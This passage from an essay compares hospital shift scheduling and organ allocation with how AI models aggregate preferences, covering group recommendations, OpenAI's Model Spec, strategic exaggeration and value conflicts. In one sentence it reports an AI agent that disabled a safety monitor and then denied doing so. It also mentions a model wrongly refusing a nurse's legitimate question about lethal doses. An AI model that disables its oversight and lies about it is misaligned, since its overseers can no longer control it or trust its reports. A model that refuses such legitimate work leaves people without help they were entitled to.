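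| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended one option, nobody assigned the choice of rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended one option, user kept the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommended one option, user delegated the choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picked the highest total, random ratings, choice unassigned | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Same, choice delegated | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
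| Picked the highest total, film ratings, choice unassigned | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Same, choice delegated | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other recommendations matched the min-max rule. So two people who ask for a joint recommendation will usually get one without learning that it depended on a choice between rules. A different model might have applied a different rule. When Du gave the same model an identical prompt again, the recommendation changed in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

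When Du told the models which of the two rules to use, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials. When the user kept the choice and both people had the same favourite, the models recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Where the rules disagreed, the models almost always explained which rule led to which option and asked the user to decide. The test covered only two people, numerical ratings and a single exchange, so models may behave differently in a long conversation among six friends.

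Asking the user is better than choosing silently, but it isn't neutral. In the case above, the user rates C at 1 and D at 4. Once they know that one rule leads to C and the other to D, choosing the rule amounts to choosing the option, and the other person has no say. A ward would have the same problem if it let Amira pick the fairness formula after she had seen everyone's requests. People should agree on the rule before they see what it would give them.

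The rule behind a model's general behaviour is harder to name. A developer can truthfully say that the reward model follows the Borda rule, but the choice of raters, the answers they compared and the later stages of training also affect whose preferences win, so an honest description would have to include them.

### Fixed limits and changeable defaults

Schedulers separate hard constraints from wishes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from a larger set of defaults. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions; for example, a model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever the user says. By default, a model would not insult people, but it should generally write a mocking "roast" if a user asks for one.

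The defaults also differ in strength. A model can adjust its tone if the conversation suggests the user would like that. It should depart from objectivity only if someone explicitly asks. Scheduling programs have nothing quite like this second kind of default, but a ward could use one. For example, the program could avoid giving a nurse four long shifts in a row unless the nurse had asked for them in writing.

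OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values when their instructions don't cover a situation. The guidance now rests on five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. Minimizing harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

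A developer can turn a limit into a default or, in scheduling terms, a hard constraint into a soft one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found that the "red lines", OpenAI's most basic commitments, had not changed. But OpenAI had moved its guidance on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already do.

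Scheduling software can enforce hard rules more reliably than AI training can. A solver that treats 11 hours of rest as a hard constraint can't return a roster that breaks it. A hard rule in the Model Spec is only a target for training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet it. Constantin notes that, a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent disabled a safety monitor and then denied it. Developers who want a limit to hold therefore also need checks outside the model, such as monitoring and restrictions on what it can access.

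A scheduler can check for 11 hours of rest between shifts by counting, but deciding whether an AI system's answer contributes to serious harm often requires judgment. Two people can support the same written limit on harm and still disagree about many of the cases it covers.

### Hearts and food

Some systems, such as organ allocation, fall between rosters and chatbots because they allocate scarce resources under one policy for everyone. More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a transplant, and each donor heart can go to only one of them.

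Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people what a heart allocation policy should achieve. Earlier studies had often asked which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues think this confuses means with ends, so they showed people two possible results for the whole system instead. In one question, option B would lead to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but 95 fewer transplants, including 55 fewer for people from disadvantaged communities.

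The researchers assumed that each person values an outcome by a weighted sum of six goals. Each choice a person makes between two options rules out some weights. In a simplified version with two goals, life-years gained and access for disadvantaged patients, one option might score 0.8 and 0.6, and the other 0.6 and 0.8. Someone who chooses the first must give life-years more than half the weight. If they then prefer an option scoring 1 and 0 to the one scoring 0.8 and 0.6, that weight must be more than three-quarters. The program picks questions that narrow the range quickly, then uses a slower method with guaranteed accuracy. With six goals, it needed about 40 answers per person.

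The study had 26 respondents, recruited through academic communities. Their weights correctly predicted about 76% of their answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding the questions they had called too close to decide. Language models that were also given the respondents' written explanations predicted no better.

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights, which gave 0.37 to life-years gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, 0.12 to the chance of a transplant within a year, 0.10 to access for patients who are biologically hard to match, 0.09 to access for people from disadvantaged communities, and 0.04 to short transport distances. They trained an allocation policy to score well under these weights and tested it in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019.

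| | Current US policy | Always choose the patient who gains most life-years | Policy trained on the average weights | Best possible with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
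| Average distance in miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score by the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The trained policy reaches 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the current policy. But choosing the patient who would gain the most life-years reaches 92% without a survey, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement. The survey mainly added better access for the two disadvantaged groups. The current policy was also never meant to maximize a score based on these weights, and the 26 people surveyed, who came from academic communities, can't represent patients or the public.

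The average also hides disagreement. For the goal concerning hard-to-match patients, the weights averaged 0.10 but had a standard deviation of 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, a few people must have cared about this goal far more than the rest did.

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, gave people more direct influence over individual decisions. The researchers worked with a non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from donors to charities. Donors, volunteers, charities and staff each helped build a model of how they would choose who gets a donation. For every donation, these models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. Participants generally felt that their models represented their views, and the researchers found that the process improved the perceived fairness of the procedure and the distribution of food.

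Standard reward models also follow the Borda rule, but few raters know this. In the food project, the vote was an explicit part of the design, so people could discuss whether Borda was the right rule and how much each group's vote should count.

The method used for hearts could also help wards, where planners usually pick the weights themselves. A ward could show nurses pairs of possible months, such as one where nine wishes go unmet, five of them from one nurse, and another where twelve go unmet but no nurse has more than three. Their choices would show how much priority they want to give the worst-off. This would weaken Flanigan and Si's objection that single comparisons can't express a concern for the overall pattern.

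### Keeping a record of who lost out

Carrying scores forward works on a ward because the same people return with new requests. It would work as well for an assistant that picks a restaurant for the same six friends each week. If the assistant chooses the restaurant with the highest total rating and one friend keeps getting places they dislike, it can give that friend's ratings more weight.

A general chatbot can rarely compensate people later for decisions that went against them. The people who judged its answers may never come back, and its behaviour on a disputed question stays much the same until developers change the model. Compensating people across unrelated questions would also be odd. Someone who lost the argument over how a model discusses abortion doesn't deserve extra influence over how it discusses car-free streets.

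Developers can still record which groups' preferred answers a model gives across thousands of questions, and investigate if the same group nearly always loses. The purpose would be to find mistakes in training, not to give each group a turn. The record alone doesn't show unfairness, because a group that often loses may be wrong about some of the questions.

Wu and Bodhwani warn that small groups are hard to measure. Suppose developers survey 2,000 people and divide them by five age bands, two genders and six religions. That makes 60 groups with an average of 33 people. If half of a group that size prefers an answer, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, and the smallest groups will have far fewer than 33. A ward with 20 nurses doesn't have this problem, because it has everyone's requests.

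### Expecting exaggeration

People have a reason to exaggerate whenever their reports affect a shared decision, so this lesson carries over widely. In Du's example, the person typing could report 10 for D instead of 4. D would then have the highest total, and that person's true rating of the result would rise from 1 to 4.

The same trick works on averaged weights. Suppose the average weight on transport distance in the heart study was 0.04, and one of the 26 respondents, whose true weight was also 0.04, claimed to care only about distance. The average would rise to 0.077. Each person's weights must add up to 1, which limits the damage as a point budget would, but one person could still nearly double a goal's importance. Medians would make this much harder, although the medians for separate goals might not add up to 1 and would then need rescaling.

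How much people exaggerate probably depends on what they have at stake, and patients on a waiting list have far more at stake than paid raters. Raters are also harder to catch than nurses, whose colleagues might find out that they lied about a wedding to get time off. It is safest to assume that people will exaggerate more once they learn that their answers affect something they care about. A pilot study with indifferent participants can't rule that out.

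The general lesson about exaggeration carries over to AI alignment, but not every theorem about it does. Highsmith's proof that no mechanism can be efficient, balanced and strategyproof depends on the requirement that everyone receive an equal caseload. A shared chatbot has no such requirement, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

### Explaining refusals and hearing appeals

In one respect, a chatbot's developers can explain refusals more easily than a ward can. Fully explaining why one person has to work on Saturday may reveal something private about a colleague, whereas developers only have to cite the rule to explain why a model won't help make a bomb. OpenAI says it publishes its Model Spec partly so that people can tell whether surprising behaviour is a mistake or intended.

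Explanations are less reliable when no written rule determined the decision. If a model prefers one answer because of scores learned from thousands of comparisons, nobody can identify which comparison was decisive. The model can write a plausible reason, but it may not be the real one. Du cites research by Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile in which language models' explanations of their group recommendations didn't clearly match the recommendations.

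Appeals also work differently. If Joan complains, her manager can move one shift and leave the rest of the roster alone. A user who objects to a default can often change it without appealing. But an appeal against a hard rule is a proposal to change it for everyone. OpenAI invites such objections and reports that many past changes to the Model Spec came from public feedback.

Some individual grievances can still be resolved without a new rule. For example, a model might refuse to answer a nurse's question about lethal doses, although she needs the answer to keep a patient safe. The rule behind the refusal may be sensible but wrongly applied in her case. Developers could let a person correct the mistake for that user, as a ward would correct a wrongly recorded leave request.

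### Who sets the limits and the rule?

Managers and planners usually set the rules on wards, within limits imposed by law. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. People outside the company can comment but don't decide. This arrangement resembles the one at the Taiwanese hospital where managers and information specialists chose the weights, except that nurses there had one elected representative on the oversight committee.

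Asking people for their preferences doesn't necessarily give them control over the rule, because the choice of questions can matter as much as the answers. In the heart study, the researchers chose the six goals with advice from clinical experts and decided to average the weights. A respondent who thought that younger patients should come first, or that nobody should lose a place because of where they live, had no way to add that goal.

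Bao and colleagues suggest that people have a legitimate claim to be heard if a decision materially affects their welfare or rights, or if they have a relevant role, expertise or responsibility. For a ward, these criteria would include patients as well as nurses. For a chatbot used worldwide, they could include almost anyone, so they are more useful for identifying who has been left out than for settling who gets a vote.

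People could vote on the aggregation rule, but that vote would also need a rule. People who disagree about outcomes may still agree on a procedure, especially if they don't yet know whom it will favour. A nurse choosing a formula for the next five years can't foresee every clash over a Saturday. But a nurse with young children knows she will want weekends off, and people who judge a chatbot already know their religion and politics. They are likely to favour whichever rule helps their side. For such lasting disagreements, an agreed procedure has to come from negotiation or from an institution that both sides accept.

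### Are values like requests?

A serious objection to this whole comparison is that values are not requests. If Joan has to work on Saturday, she loses something she wanted, but she can accept that Amira had a fair claim too. Someone who believes that a chatbot must never help cheat old people out of their savings isn't asking for a share of anything. Outvoting them doesn't answer their argument, and letting them win on another question doesn't make up for losing this one.

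Adding up scores makes the problem worse because, as Bao and colleagues point out, a high score on one value can hide a severe violation of another. They describe a hospital official who urgently needs a briefing for the board about a suspected data leak. Suppose one draft includes patients' details and scores 10 for usefulness and −5 for privacy, while another leaves them out and scores 4 and 0. With weights of 0.6 for usefulness and 0.4 for privacy, the first draft totals 4 and the second 2.4, so the program chooses the draft that exposes patients' details.

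Schedulers have an answer to this example, since they don't trade everything off either. A ward can forbid Chloe from working without Ana, however much inconvenience that causes. Bao and colleagues likewise propose applying privacy, safety and legal limits before the system weighs anything else. OpenAI takes a similar view of its red lines, which its *Model Spec* (2025) introduced by calling human safety and human rights "paramount".

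But hard constraints work only if they are compatible. One person may think a model must never tell a dying patient about assisted suicide, while another thinks withholding lawful medical information is a grave wrong. If both views become hard constraints, every answer breaks one of them. When the Suita waterworks' constraints conflicted, the program had to break one, and planners had already decided which. Absolute limits also become unworkable when they cover small risks, since a model that had to avoid any chance of contributing to someone's death could hardly discuss medicine.

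Some decisions involve trading off values, whether or not anyone wants to. Every way of allocating donor hearts saves some people and leaves others to die. The current American policy implies some balance between survival, access and distance, though perhaps nobody chose it deliberately. Refusing to compare these goals wouldn't protect any of them. Asking people about the balance at least lets others criticize it.

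This reply justifies having a procedure, but it doesn't show that the winning option is right. A model that helped cheat old people would be behaving badly even if most raters approved. Aggregation is better understood as a way for people who disagree to make a decision they must share, while they keep arguing about who is correct. That gives developers good reason to publish the aggregation rule and let people challenge it, but much less reason to treat a moral conviction as a weighted request that enough other people's convenience could override.
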